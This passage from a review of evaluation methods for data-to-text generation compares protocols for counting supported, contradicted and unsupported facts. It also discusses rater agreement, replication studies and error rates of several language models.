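The 2021 instructions told raters to ignore unsupported facts. Under this rule, Text 2 has one supported fact and no contradictions, the same as it would without the Cannes prize. Text 3 has no supported facts and no contradictions, the same as an empty text. Ignoring unsupported facts may be practical for sports reports, where human writers add a lot of background that is not in the statistics. But a system can then fill its reports with invented facts without being penalized, as long as they concern things the statistics do not cover.

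A system can also do better than another on one count and worse on the other. In 2017, one system averaged 3.05 supported and 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence, and another averaged 2.43 and 1.16. The data contradicted about a third of the facts counted for each system, so the first may simply have put more facts into each sentence.

Text that packs more figures into each sentence can get a higher count of supported facts without being more accurate. A simple template from 2017 fits eight figures into each sentence about a player. In the 2021 evaluation, raters found 7.57 supported facts per sentence in basketball reports written from a template, against 3.63 in reports written by people. The contradiction counts were almost identical, at 0.08 and 0.07, so the template's higher count of supported facts came from longer lists of statistics, not greater accuracy.

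Raters who see isolated sentences also miss errors that depend on context. In one text, for example, the phrase "added 15 points" implied that Isaiah Thomas played for the wrong team, but only when read with the surrounding sentences.

### Marking every error

Thomson and Reiter wanted a method that would work on whole reports of about 300 words. Their annotators highlight each error, assign it to a category and write a correction, with an explanation if one would help.

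| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect number | Figures and numbers written as words |
| Incorrect named entity | People, places, organisations and days of the week |
| Incorrect word | Any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that was behind |
| Context error | A phrase that leads to a false inference because of the text around it |
| Not checkable | A claim that nobody can check, or that would take too long to check |
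| Other | Any other mistake, as a last resort |

Earlier versions included more linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

To qualify for the main task, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had to find at least 70 per cent of the known errors in a test report. Everyone was paid for the test. Of the eighteen people who took it, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and one passed but took no further work. The other three annotated all 21 reports. All three played or watched basketball regularly. They marked the errors in Word documents because there was no dedicated software.

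Annotators judge the text against the real world, and if a sentence can be corrected in several ways, they choose the one with the fewest mistakes. The researchers then merge the three sets of annotations by hand. They ignore small differences in what people highlighted, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics". If one annotator has broken a written rule, they use the version that follows it. For example, a wrong day of the week counts as an incorrect named entity under the rules, so they overrule an annotator who called it an incorrect word. The majority decides the remaining cases, but 21 of the 418 errors had no majority. Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators per report, but this cost more and made little difference to the results.

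Each worker earned $8 per report and Amazon charged a 20 per cent fee, so three workers cost $28.80 per report. The researchers also spent about 30 minutes on each report. The method is expensive for routine testing, but Thomson and Reiter intended it as a standard for testing cheaper methods.

### Four kinds of error

Kasner and Dušek (2024) adapted the method for a larger study in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*. They tested four language models from 2023 on weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and short descriptions of people, films, companies and countries. Unlike Thomson and Reiter, they judged the texts against the data. They also reduced the categories to four, partly to improve agreement, and did not separate wrong names from wrong numbers.

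An error is "incorrect" if it contradicts the data and "not checkable" if the data can't show whether it is true. These labels correspond to "contradicted" and "unsupported". A fact that gives the wrong impression in context is "misleading", and "other" covers problems such as bad grammar, repetition and irrelevance.

The instructions illustrate all four with a description of the Nokia 3310 phone. The data list three colours (black, blue and grey) and a display of 320 by 240 pixels.

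| Words in the text | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "produced in Finland" | Not checkable | The data do not say where the phone is made |
| "320x320" | Incorrect | The data give 320 by 240 |
| "available in black color" | Misleading | It suggests that there are no other colours |
| A closing remark that the data seem incomplete | Other | It is irrelevant to a description of the phone |

The colour example shows what the "misleading" label adds. The phone does come in black, so a rater who counts facts would mark that claim as supported, and an all-or-nothing rater would have no clear reason to fail it.

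Kasner and Dušek hired 100 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They required a perfect approval record on at least ten earlier tasks, but did not describe a qualifying test like Thomson and Reiter's. Each person marked 20 texts, with the data displayed as tables or interactive charts. The median time was 47 minutes, or a little over two minutes per text. At £9 an hour, the pay comes to about 35 pence per text before any fees.

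The instructions also require annotators to mark a fact as not checkable if it is probably true but does not follow from the data. If they are unsure whether something is an error at all, they leave it unmarked. Under the strict prompt in *Averaging Bias*, raters instead reject a sentence when in doubt. "Just over an hour and a half" for 98 minutes could therefore pass under the first protocol and fail under the second, even if both raters were equally unsure.

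Researchers still use these categories, with some changes. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has separate labels for incoherent and repetitive text, which leaves "other" for whatever remains. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) keeps the four labels but replaces crowd workers with three researchers from the project, because the task was too complex for crowdsourcing. These researchers have the necessary expertise, but they may find it hard to be impartial about their own project's results, especially if they can recognise which system wrote a text.

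### The four film texts compared

The table applies each protocol to the four texts about The Long Field. No reference text is available, so only the source table can provide support. Thomson and Reiter's method depends on real-world facts, so its results are for a hypothetical case in which the film won nothing at Cannes and nobody can find any reviews.

| Protocol | Text 1 (three supported) | Text 2 (one supported, one unsupported) | Text 3 (two unsupported) | Text 4 (three supported, one contradicted) |
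| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ToTTo* | Faithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| *SCOPE*, each text against the other three | 3 wins | 1 loss, 2 ties | 1 loss, 2 ties | 1 loss, 2 ties |
| Entity counting: precision | 100% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Entity counting: F1 | 75% | 29% | 0% | 67% |
| Fact counting: supported | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fact counting: contradicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thomson and Reiter: errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
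| Kasner and Dušek: errors | 0 | 1 not checkable | 2 not checkable | 1 incorrect |

Text 1 ranks first or ties for first under every protocol, but the order of the others changes. Text 4 ranks second on entity counting and ties with Text 1 on supported facts. It ranks last on the WikiTableT scale and when researchers count only contradictions. Text 3 ranks last on most measures, but it ties for first when researchers count only contradictions because it never mentions anything in the table.

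If the film really had won at Cannes, Text 2 would have no errors under Thomson and Reiter's method and would tie with Text 1.

Labelled spans are the most useful of these records for choosing between systems, because a researcher can work out the all-or-nothing verdict from them and count contradictions separately from inventions. But they do not show how many supported facts a text contains, so a text with almost no content can look excellent. Counting the supported facts as well would solve this.

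### How many errors a mistake makes

Raters can count errors only if they can tell where one error ends and the next begins. In the sample report that Thomson and Reiter use to explain their method, the Grizzlies had a "strong" first half and "out-scored" the Suns 59-42. They were actually behind, 46-52. The annotations mark both numbers, "strong" and "out-scored" as four separate errors. But a rater who counts facts might reasonably see a single contradiction, because the two wrong words follow from the wrong score.

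Rules can settle some of these cases. Thomson and Reiter counted a score such as "30-20" as two errors if both numbers were wrong. They had no rule for a sentence saying that a player "led the bench" when he had started the game and played badly, and some annotators marked one error while others marked two. It is also unclear whether a pronoun counts as a second error when a report names the Bucks instead of the Lakers and then calls them "they".

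Fact counts may reflect the same uncertainty. For human-written basketball sentences, raters counted an average of 2.04 supported facts in 2017 and 3.63 in 2021. The evaluations used different samples of sentences, which may explain part of the gap. Raters may also have divided sentences into facts differently, especially since the later group had worked examples.

Raters can also disagree about how much to highlight. Kasner and Dušek ask for all the words related to the error and nothing else, but in Text 2 a rater might still highlight only "Cannes" or the whole sentence about the prize. Both choices count as one error, but the first marks 9 per cent of the words and the second 55 per cent. Annotators who deleted unsupported phrases for *ToTTo* often disagreed about verbs that the table supposedly supported. For example, a table that lists an athlete under a championship suggests that she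 competed there but does not contain the word "competed".

When a text combines facts that do not belong together, the protocols can give very different error counts. In the sentence that credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and six rebounds, a rater who counts facts finds two contradictions, while a rater who follows Thomson and Reiter's rule of fewest corrections finds one error. A rater who only checks whether entities appear in the table may find none, because the name and both numbers are there. The rule of fewest corrections makes counts more consistent, but it also affects how errors are categorized. This error is classed as a wrong name because changing the name corrects both facts at once. If the sentence had given Williams only Hill's points, the error could equally well be a wrong name or a wrong number.

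Some sentences are too confused to mark error by error. In Thomson and Reiter's pilot study, a sentence in one report gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118-0 in a playoff series, although the game was not a playoff. Annotators could see that the sentence was nonsense but struggled to identify individual errors, a difficulty they would not have had if they only had to rate the whole sentence as supported or unsupported.

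Raters also mark errors that are not there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowd workers marked errors in short highlights taken from longer descriptions. Experts then checked 20 marked spans of each type and found that slightly over half contained no error. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as wrong when they could not find it quickly in the source. The sources were prose, but a large table could cause the same problem. Raters of an earlier set of highlights had a simpler task, choosing between no errors, hallucination, contradiction and both, but these labels do not show how many errors a text has.

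### Long texts and short ones

Longer texts have more room for errors, as Kasner and Dušek point out about Mistral, one of the models they tested. Annotators marked an average of 3.85 errors in each Mistral text and 3.18 in each Llama 2 text, but Mistral's texts were longer, averaging 115 tokens compared with 84 for Llama 2. Mistral therefore made fewer errors per 100 tokens, about 3.4 compared with about 3.8 for Llama 2.

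Neither the total number of errors nor the error rate is always the right measure. A reader who needs a single weather forecast will see every error in it, so the total matters, and a shorter forecast with the same essential facts is better. An error rate is fairer when a longer text gives the reader more useful information, but padding also lowers the rate. Text 2 has one error in 11 words, or about nine per 100. If it said three times that Ana Ruiz directed the film, the rate would fall to about five per 100, unless the raters also marked the repetition as an error.

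## How far raters agree, and whether their results repeat

A count of facts or errors is only useful if other raters would get a similar count. Researchers can test this within a study by having several people rate the same text. WikiTableT collected only one rating per text, so it did not allow this test. Researchers can also repeat the study with new raters. They have done both for the 2021 fact count for sports reports, and the new raters' counts of contradictions were very different from the original ones.

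### One fact count, run three times

*Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Puduppully and Lapata, 2021) used the count to compare a new system, which plans a report's content before writing it, with older systems and human writers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 131 workers completed 600 counting tasks, with three judging each set of four sentences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for supported facts and 0.42 for contradicted ones, well below the 0.67 that Krippendorff suggests as a minimum. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (2022) used the same kind of count for a later system and reported an alpha of 0.43.

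In 2023, two laboratories repeated the basketball half of the 2021 study for ReproHum, a project in which research groups rerun published human evaluations. They used the original sentences and instructions and recruited workers by the original rules, which required at least 1,000 earlier tasks, an approval rate above 98 per cent and residence in an English-speaking country. Under the project's rules, they could not contact the original researchers directly or confer with each other.

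In *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, Watson and Gkatzia (2023) at the Edinburgh laboratory used 167 workers and got an alpha of −0.12 for supported facts and 0.12 for contradicted ones. In *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system*, González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz (2023) in Santiago de Compostela used 144 workers and got 0.19 and 0.22. They warn that the comparison with 2021 is not quite fair, because the original alphas also cover baseball. But the fact counts changed too, and the table gives their averages per basketball sentence.

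| Source of the sentences | Supported: 2021 | Supported: Edinburgh | Supported: Santiago | Contradicted: 2021 | Contradicted: Edinburgh | Contradicted: Santiago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human writers | 3.63 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| Template | 7.57 | 6.32 | 6.27 | 0.08 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Basic neural system | 3.92 | 5.10 | 4.42 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| Neural system from 2020 | 5.08 | 4.95 | 4.31 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 1.22 |
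| Puduppully and Lapata's system | 4.00 | 4.55 | 4.08 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.55 |

In human-written sentences, the count of contradicted facts rose from 0.07 to 1.525 in Edinburgh. The template fills fixed sentences with figures from the table, so it should hardly ever contradict the table. Yet the Edinburgh workers found 1.36 contradictions per sentence in its output, and the Santiago workers found 0.90. Most of these must be the raters' mistakes.

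The new system's advantage also became less clear. In 2021, it had significantly fewer contradictions than both of the other neural systems. In Santiago, only the difference from the basic neural system remained significant, and in Edinburgh neither difference was significant. Watson and Gkatzia conclude that the original results are not reproducible.

That seems right about the size and significance of the differences, but a little too negative about the ranking. Five sources make ten pairs, and the Edinburgh counts of contradictions put nine of them in the same order as in 2021. A random ranking would match at least that many only once in 24 tries on average. The Santiago counts matched the 2021 order for eight of the ten pairs. In all three studies, the template had the most supported facts and the basic neural system had the most contradictions.

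Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, measured how much the three studies differ. They took the standard deviation of each system's scores as a percentage of the mean, corrected for the small number of studies. The result averaged 12 for supported facts, which they class as medium, and 85 for contradicted facts, where anything above about 30 is poor. This measure gives high values for rare events, because even a change from 0.1 to 0.3 errors counts as large, but a rise from 0.07 to 1.525 is large by any measure.

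Repeating an evaluation with new raters can also reverse a ranking. In a separate evaluation in the 2021 paper, workers chose the better of two basketball reports for grammar, coherence and conciseness. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) describes two repeats of this evaluation. One confirmed every finding, with the template last on all three qualities, but the other ranked the template first.

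### Seventeen raters closer to home

Watson and Gkatzia then gave the counting task to 17 colleagues and students with experience in AI. Alpha rose to 0.65 for supported facts and 0.56 for contradicted ones. These raters counted 0.06 contradictions per human-written basketball sentence, almost exactly the original figure.

This extra study covered only 20 tasks, two for each system in each sport, with two raters per task instead of three. Its averages for individual systems therefore mean little, as Watson and Gkatzia acknowledge. For example, human writers scored well ahead of the template on supported facts, reversing a result that both repeats had confirmed. The alphas are also hard to compare because the local raters judged both sports, while the Edinburgh crowd judged only basketball.

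Even if the improvement is real, its cause is uncertain. The local raters differed from the crowd workers in education and in their connection to the researchers. They were also unpaid, so they had no financial reason to rush. None of them failed the attention check, which crowd workers failed 121 times while Watson and Gkatzia collected 300 valid answers.

The raters' comments are at least as useful as their alpha scores. Many disagreed with the original study's claim that raters needed no knowledge of basketball or baseball, saying they had been confused and had to look up phrases. Some wanted a layout with less scrolling, and others did not know what counted as a "fact".

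### Raters who divide facts differently

The last complaint may explain much of the low agreement on supported facts. "The Grizzlies defeated the Suns 102-91" could be counted as one fact (the result), two (the two scores) or three (the winner and the two scores). The workers had examples of correct counts, but these could not cover every sentence.

Suppose one rater counts 3, 4, 5 and 6 supported facts in four sentences. Another divides every fact in two and counts 6, 8, 10 and 12. They agree perfectly about which sentences contain more facts, and the correlation between their counts is 1. But alpha compares the numbers themselves. If it measures disagreement by squared differences, the calculation is:

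α = 1 − 21.5 / 18.7 = −0.15

The average squared difference between the two raters' counts for the same sentence is 21.5, compared with 18.7 for any two of the eight counts. Because the first average is larger, alpha is negative, so two careful raters can get an alpha below zero just by dividing facts differently. The Edinburgh figure of −0.12 therefore does not prove that the workers answered at random.

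But different ways of dividing facts cannot explain the contradictions workers reported in the template's sentences, because a sentence with nothing false in it has zero contradicted facts however a rater divides it. Workers may have misread the table, misunderstood the question or entered numbers without checking. Some may also have counted unsupported facts as contradicted, although the instructions told them to ignore these. That could have raised the count for human writers, who add background from outside the table, but not for the template, which adds none.

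### Agreement by word, text and domain

Raters who mark spans don't have to decide how many facts a sentence contains, but they can still disagree about which words to mark. Kasner and Dušek had two annotators mark errors in the same 100 texts and calculated the correlation between them at three levels, treating each category of error separately. The correlation was 0.36 for individual words, 0.53 for the number of errors in each text and 0.85 for the average number in each domain, such as weather forecasts or phone descriptions.

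Some disagreements disappear when researchers count errors instead of words, because two annotators who highlight different amounts of text for the same error still agree on the count. The counts also match when each annotator marks a different error, so agreement on counts per text somewhat overstates how far the annotators agree.

The rise from texts to domains has a different cause. In a simple model, each annotator's count is the true number of errors plus some random noise. If T is the variance of the true numbers and N is the variance of the noise, the expected correlation between two annotators is:

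r = T / (T + N)

With T = 1 and N = 0.9, r is 0.53, as it was for single texts. If each domain has 20 texts and the annotators' counts are averaged by domain, the noise variance N falls to 0.9/20, or 0.045. If the domains were all alike, their true averages would also vary less, T would fall to 0.05, and averaging would leave r at 0.53. But if a fifth of the true variance lies between domains, T falls only to 0.24, and r rises to 0.84.

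The figure of 0.85 partly reflects large differences between the domains. Weather forecasts had more than eight errors per text on average, while descriptions of people, films and places had roughly one. Two annotators will notice a gap like that even if they often mark different words. The figure therefore gives good reason to trust a finding that models make more errors in forecasts, but less reason to trust a small difference between two models, because their true averages are closer together. A single annotator's mark is also weak evidence that a particular word is wrong.

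The same reasoning explains how the Edinburgh workers could have an alpha near zero and still rank the sources of the sentences in nearly the original order. Each average combined the answers to 60 tasks. But averaging removes only errors that vary from rater to rater. If most raters see contradictions that are not there, adding more raters will not correct the inflated rate. Correlation does not reveal such a bias either, because the counts of an annotator who always marks twice as many errors as a colleague can still correlate perfectly with the colleague's.

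### Which errors annotators miss

Thomson and Reiter report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for agreement on the type of error, which is high for this kind of work. They calculated it after correcting annotations that broke the written rules, and it covers only errors that at least two of the three annotators had marked. Their table of how often the annotators agreed on each type leaves out the 21 errors for which no type had a majority.

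| Type of error | Errors | All three annotators agreed | One annotator did not mark it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 184 | 124 (67%) | 42 (23%) |
| Name | 105 | 75 (71%) | 21 (20%) |
| Word | 80 | 29 (36%) | 27 (34%) |
| Context | 19 | 7 (37%) | 9 (47%) |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Annotators agreed about twice as often on wrong names and numbers as on wrong words, probably because they can look up a score but have to judge whether a first half was "strong". Zhou and colleagues found that raters of financial summaries also agreed more about numbers than about analysis.

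In the most common disagreement, one annotator had not marked the error at all. Thomson and Reiter judged that most of these were real errors that the annotator had missed. The kappa of 0.79 seems to ignore such omissions. Recalculating kappa from the published breakdown, with "no error" as another type, gives about 0.6.

The same breakdown gives a rough estimate of how much a majority vote helps. If the three annotators missed errors independently and equally often, each missed about 11 per cent of them, and a majority vote would miss about 4 per cent. The true rate for a majority vote is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to notice is usually hard for the others too.

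For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues had two annotators label each text independently. The annotators agreed on 91.8 per cent of texts and 78.8 per cent of spans, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. These figures pool restaurant descriptions with news summaries and answers to questions, and they do not correct for chance. About 43 per cent of the texts contained a hallucination, so two people labelling texts at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Correcting for this turns 91.8 per cent into roughly 0.83 on the scale of alpha. That is far higher than in the fact-counting studies, but judging whether a text contains any hallucination is also easier than counting facts.

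### Carelessness, missing knowledge and unclear definitions

These three causes of disagreement need different remedies.

There is plenty of evidence of carelessness. More than half of the people who took Thomson and Reiter's qualifying test made no effort, and the Santiago laboratory had to replace 59 answers that failed the attention check. The check rejected anyone who reported 20 or more facts in a sentence, but it was weak, since a worker who entered "three supported, one contradicted" every time would have passed.

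Even careful raters can make mistakes when they lack the relevant knowledge. The crowd workers had a sheet explaining the statistics, but sports reports also have their own vocabulary. For example, a player has a "double-double" if he reaches double figures in exactly two of five statistics. Thomson and Reiter found that the systems they studied almost always used such terms wrongly, so a rater who did not know the terms would miss real errors. The local raters in Edinburgh counted an average of 0.25 contradictions per template sentence for basketball and 0.50 for baseball, which has more complicated tables. The totals were only four and eight, but they suggest that careful people also see errors that are not there when they do not understand the data.

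Even experts can disagree when a term is not clearly defined. Thomson and Reiter's pilot annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Knowing more about basketball would not have settled the disagreement, since both meanings are in use.

The pattern of disagreements can help identify their cause. A careless rater makes errors everywhere, including in sentences that are plainly correct. A rater who lacks knowledge errs mainly on technical terms and unfamiliar columns. If two raters define a fact differently, one will usually count more facts than the other, but their counts will rise and fall together. Alpha alone doesn't show these patterns, so it would help if studies also published each rater's answers.

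### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy for carelessness is to select raters with a test of the task. Thomson and Reiter's early workers often spent little time on the task and submitted poor annotations or none. This stopped when the researchers accepted only workers who had Amazon's "master" qualification and an American bachelor's degree. These workers asked for clarification, and the annotations of those who also passed the qualifying test were similar to the researchers' own. Thomson and Reiter introduced several measures together, so their results don't show how much the test contributed. The "master" qualification is also hard to interpret. An experienced worker told González-Corbelle and colleagues that even the workers don't know how Amazon awards it.

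The same worker advised them to require 10,000 approved tasks instead of 1,000, because low requirements tend to produce "some terrible results". They could not try this because they had to keep to the original rules. They suspect, though nobody has tested it, that 1,000 tasks was enough in 2021 but not in 2023, which would explain why the original researchers got better agreement from the same platform.

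Higher pay alone does not seem to be enough to produce good agreement. Both repeat studies paid the UK living wage (£10.90 an hour in the Santiago study) and had poor agreement, while the unpaid local raters agreed best. Thomson and Reiter paid about $20 an hour and Niu and colleagues $25, with good results, but both also chose their annotators carefully. Thomson and Reiter consider reasonable pay essential for recruiting good workers, and there is an ethical case for it regardless of its effect on alpha.

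There is less evidence about remedies for missing knowledge and unclear definitions. Thomson and Reiter's three final annotators all followed basketball, but the study had no comparison group of people who didn't. Their glossary failed because it complicated the task and people did not look up terms they thought they already knew. Written rules worked better for questions such as whether "30-20" is one error or two, but partly because the researchers applied the rules themselves afterwards. Kasner and Dušek reduced the number of categories partly to improve agreement, but did not measure agreement under the longer list.

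Belz and colleagues examined 26 sets of human evaluations that laboratories had repeated between 2023 and 2025, and found that results tended to repeat better with more raters and simpler tasks. In seven of the eight sets that repeated best, raters chose from at most three possible answers. In the two that repeated worst, raters had to count things: contradicted facts in the basketball reports in one, and redundancies in texts generated from data in the other. Comparisons between outputs repeated somewhat better than direct ratings, with an average variation of 16 against 23. These are associations across very different studies, so they do not prove that changing the format would make a particular study more reliable.

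Using many raters did not make the count of contradicted facts consistent. It was the only evaluation with seven or more raters whose variation was above 23. Asking a yes-or-no question did not guarantee repeatable results either. In one study, two raters, who could check the internet, decided whether definitions of scientific terms contained factual errors. Both raters found an error in 16, 33 and 67 per cent of the definitions from three systems. When another laboratory repeated the study with two new raters, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 per cent, so the system that had looked by far the best now looked slightly the worst.

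Comparisons look more promising for judgements close to faithfulness. In two studies by overlapping teams, raters chose which of two rewritten sentences was closer in meaning to the original, and the results varied by only 4 and 6 per cent across three laboratories. When raters in another study scored the preservation of meaning from 0 to 100, the variation was 30 per cent. But a comparison shows only which text is better, so a researcher who needs to know how often a system contradicts its table still has to ask someone to find the contradictions.

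## What the ratings show about errors in generated text

Contradictions and unsupported statements both make a text unfaithful, but a change that reduces one often doesn't affect the other. Researchers can see this only if they count the two separately. The origin of unsupported statements is easier to trace, because the people who wrote the training texts made similar additions.

### Additions in the training texts

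WikiBio is a dataset of Wikipedia biographies with their fact tables. In 2019, Dhingra and colleagues asked workers about its reference texts, and the majority found extra information in 62 per cent of them. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) put the share of texts that diverge from their tables at about two thirds. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2019) found no matching record for about 40 per cent of the content in RotoWire, a dataset of basketball reports with score tables. The RotoWire figure is arguably worse because it measures the share of content without a match, while a single extra detail is enough to count a biography among the 62 per cent.

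The way training works explains why systems pick up this habit. Training adjusts a model so that it gives a high probability to each word of the reference text, given the table and the words before it. It does this by minimising a loss:

loss = −Σ log p(word | table, earlier words)

The training loss is a sum over every word of the reference text, whether or not the writer took it from the table. Suppose 1,000 film tables have no row for awards, but 150 of the reference texts mention a prize anyway. If nothing in the tables predicts which ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 0.15 to a sentence about a prize. A program that picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities will then mention a prize for about 150 of the next 1,000 such films. It also has to name a festival, and because the table doesn't list one, it will tend to name one that was common in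 training.

A program that always picks the most probable continuation will usually leave the prize out, because its probability is only 0.15. But if 60 per cent of biographies give a nationality that their tables lack, the same program may add one to every biography it generates, making the error more common in its output than in the human-written text.

An experiment in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (August 2026) suggests that systems do pick up such habits. The researchers used the five kinds of data from Kasner and Dušek's study and models from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025. They trained a copy of a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on WebNLG, whose human-written texts keep fairly close to their data. Then they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on texts written by either the original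 or the copy. Two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the errors. The table gives the average number of errors per text across the five kinds of data.

| Writer of the texts | Unsupported: GPT-5.1 | Unsupported: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contradicted: GPT-5.1 | Contradicted: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original large model | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Small model trained on its texts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.06 |
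| Large model trained on WebNLG | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Small model trained on that model's texts | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In both cases, the small model made almost exactly as many additions as the model it had learned from. The two judges disagree about how many additions there were, but both sets of counts show this pattern. The small model made more contradictions than its teacher in both cases, but by GPT-5.1's count it made the most after learning from the more accurate teacher. Good examples seem to teach a model to avoid additions more easily than they teach it to read a long table correctly.

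Training directly on WebNLG had a similar effect on a middle-sized model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 counted fewer unsupported statements in the model's texts after training (0.14 per text, down from 0.38) but more contradictions (1.18, up from 0.75). The smallest model got worse on both. Most of its errors were in its weather forecasts, which grew from an average of 126 tokens to 767.

The large model made 2.0 errors per text when trained on KELM-Q1, a dataset whose texts a program wrote automatically, against 0.6 when trained on WebNLG. This fits the idea that loosely matched pairs produce unfaithful systems, but KELM-Q1 also has fewer than half as many examples as WebNLG. The published comparison does not separate additions from contradictions.

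### Human counts for models from 2023

Kasner and Dušek prompted their models to write a brief paragraph in which every fact could be derived from the data, and to add no extra information, but the annotators still found plenty of added information in the output.

| Model (2023) | Contradicted statements per text | Unsupported statements per text | Texts with a contradiction | Texts with an unsupported statement |
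| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 53% | 57% |
| Mistral | 2.03 | 1.12 | 54% | 50% |
| Zephyr | 1.44 | 0.77 | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 38% | 29% |

Contradictions were the most common error for every model. The human annotators found an average of more than two per text only for Mistral, one of the three open models (the ones anyone can download). The paper states that all three averaged more than two, but this is true only of the counts by GPT-4, which served as an automatic judge.

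The lead of contradictions over unsupported statements is much smaller when one counts the texts containing each kind of error instead of the errors themselves, because contradictions were more concentrated. Among the open models' texts, those with any contradiction had three or four on average, while those with any unsupported statement had about two. Llama 2 produced more contradictions than unsupported statements, but slightly more of its texts contained an unsupported statement than a contradiction.

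The mix of error types also depended on the data. For short descriptions of entities from Wikidata, annotators marked 1.01 unsupported statements and 0.11 contradictions per text. Weather forecasts, which were the longest texts, had the most errors overall. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple and make mistakes when it is complex.

Their own figures support only part of this. The four models averaged 0.91 unsupported statements per text over all the data, and the three open models averaged 1.05, so the Wikidata figure of 1.01 is typical. The Wikidata texts are unusual in having almost no contradictions.

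### Simple inputs and complex ones

The cross-domain study allows a fuller test because it publishes separate counts of each error type for each kind of data. The two automatic judges, not people, produced these counts. The next table averages them over the three sizes of Qwen3 model, none of which had extra training.

| Data | Input length (tokens) | Contradicted: GPT-5.1 | Contradicted: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unsupported: GPT-5.1 | Unsupported: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
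| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikidata entities | 122 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Ice hockey games | 335 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 3.09 | 4.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Health charts | 3,742 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Complex inputs lead to contradictions, and the judges ranked the five kinds of data in the same order. Length is only part of the reason. The phone data are almost four times as long as the hockey data but led to fewer contradictions, and the health charts are slightly longer than the weather data but led to far fewer. A phone description can copy one field after another, whereas a forecast has to condense readings taken several times a day over five days, each with its own date, temperature and sky conditions.

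The study includes one sample forecast from its best small model. The forecast's only mistake is the day. It gives 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January, but the table lists them for the evening of 3 January.

The evidence on additions is mixed. GPT-5.1 marked the most unsupported statements in the phone descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the most in the Wikidata texts. But the Wikidata texts are only about 35 tokens long. GPT-5.1 marked 1.1 unsupported statements per 100 tokens for Wikidata, 0.7 for hockey and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was also highest for Wikidata. Simple inputs therefore may not lead to more additions per text, but additions make up a larger share of the text.

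An example from the judges' instructions shows how text can end up with unsupported details. The data on Aditi Bhagwat contain only an occupation (television actor) and a date of birth. The sample text calls her a "popular Indian television actor", but the data include neither her popularity nor her nationality. A writer with only two facts to report may add details like these to make the sentence sound natural.

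### Additions by stronger models

The type of error also shifts as models improve. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, counted 1.54 contradictions per text for the smallest Qwen3 model, 0.75 for the middle one, 0.50 for the largest and 0.11 for GPT-4.1, a stronger model from 2025. Unsupported statements fell from 0.53 per text for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for the middle one, then barely changed, at 0.35 for the largest and 0.40 for GPT-4.1. In 100 phone descriptions by GPT-4.1, the judge marked one contradiction and 104 unsupported statements.

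This result calls for some caution because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not rate GPT-4.1. However, Niu and colleagues' human annotators had already found many additions in restaurant texts by a strong model, the 2023 version of GPT-4. More than half of the errors they marked in those texts were of one kind, unsupported claims based on null values.

Some protocols, such as the 2021 basketball evaluation, tell raters to ignore unsupported facts. If GPT-5.1's counts are right, raters following that instruction now would leave out about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's errors.

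### Human annotation in the 2026 study

In the cross-domain study, three of the researchers also marked errors themselves in 240 texts, which four systems had generated from the same 60 inputs. Their published counts combine all types of error.

| Data | Large model | Small model, no extra training | Small model trained on WebNLG | Small model trained on a large model's texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
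| Phones | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| Ice hockey games | 0.42 | 1.50 | 4.47 | 0.22 |
| Health charts | 1.25 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.72 |
| Weather | 0.78 | 3.89 | 3.42 | 1.67 |
| Wikidata entities | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.56 |

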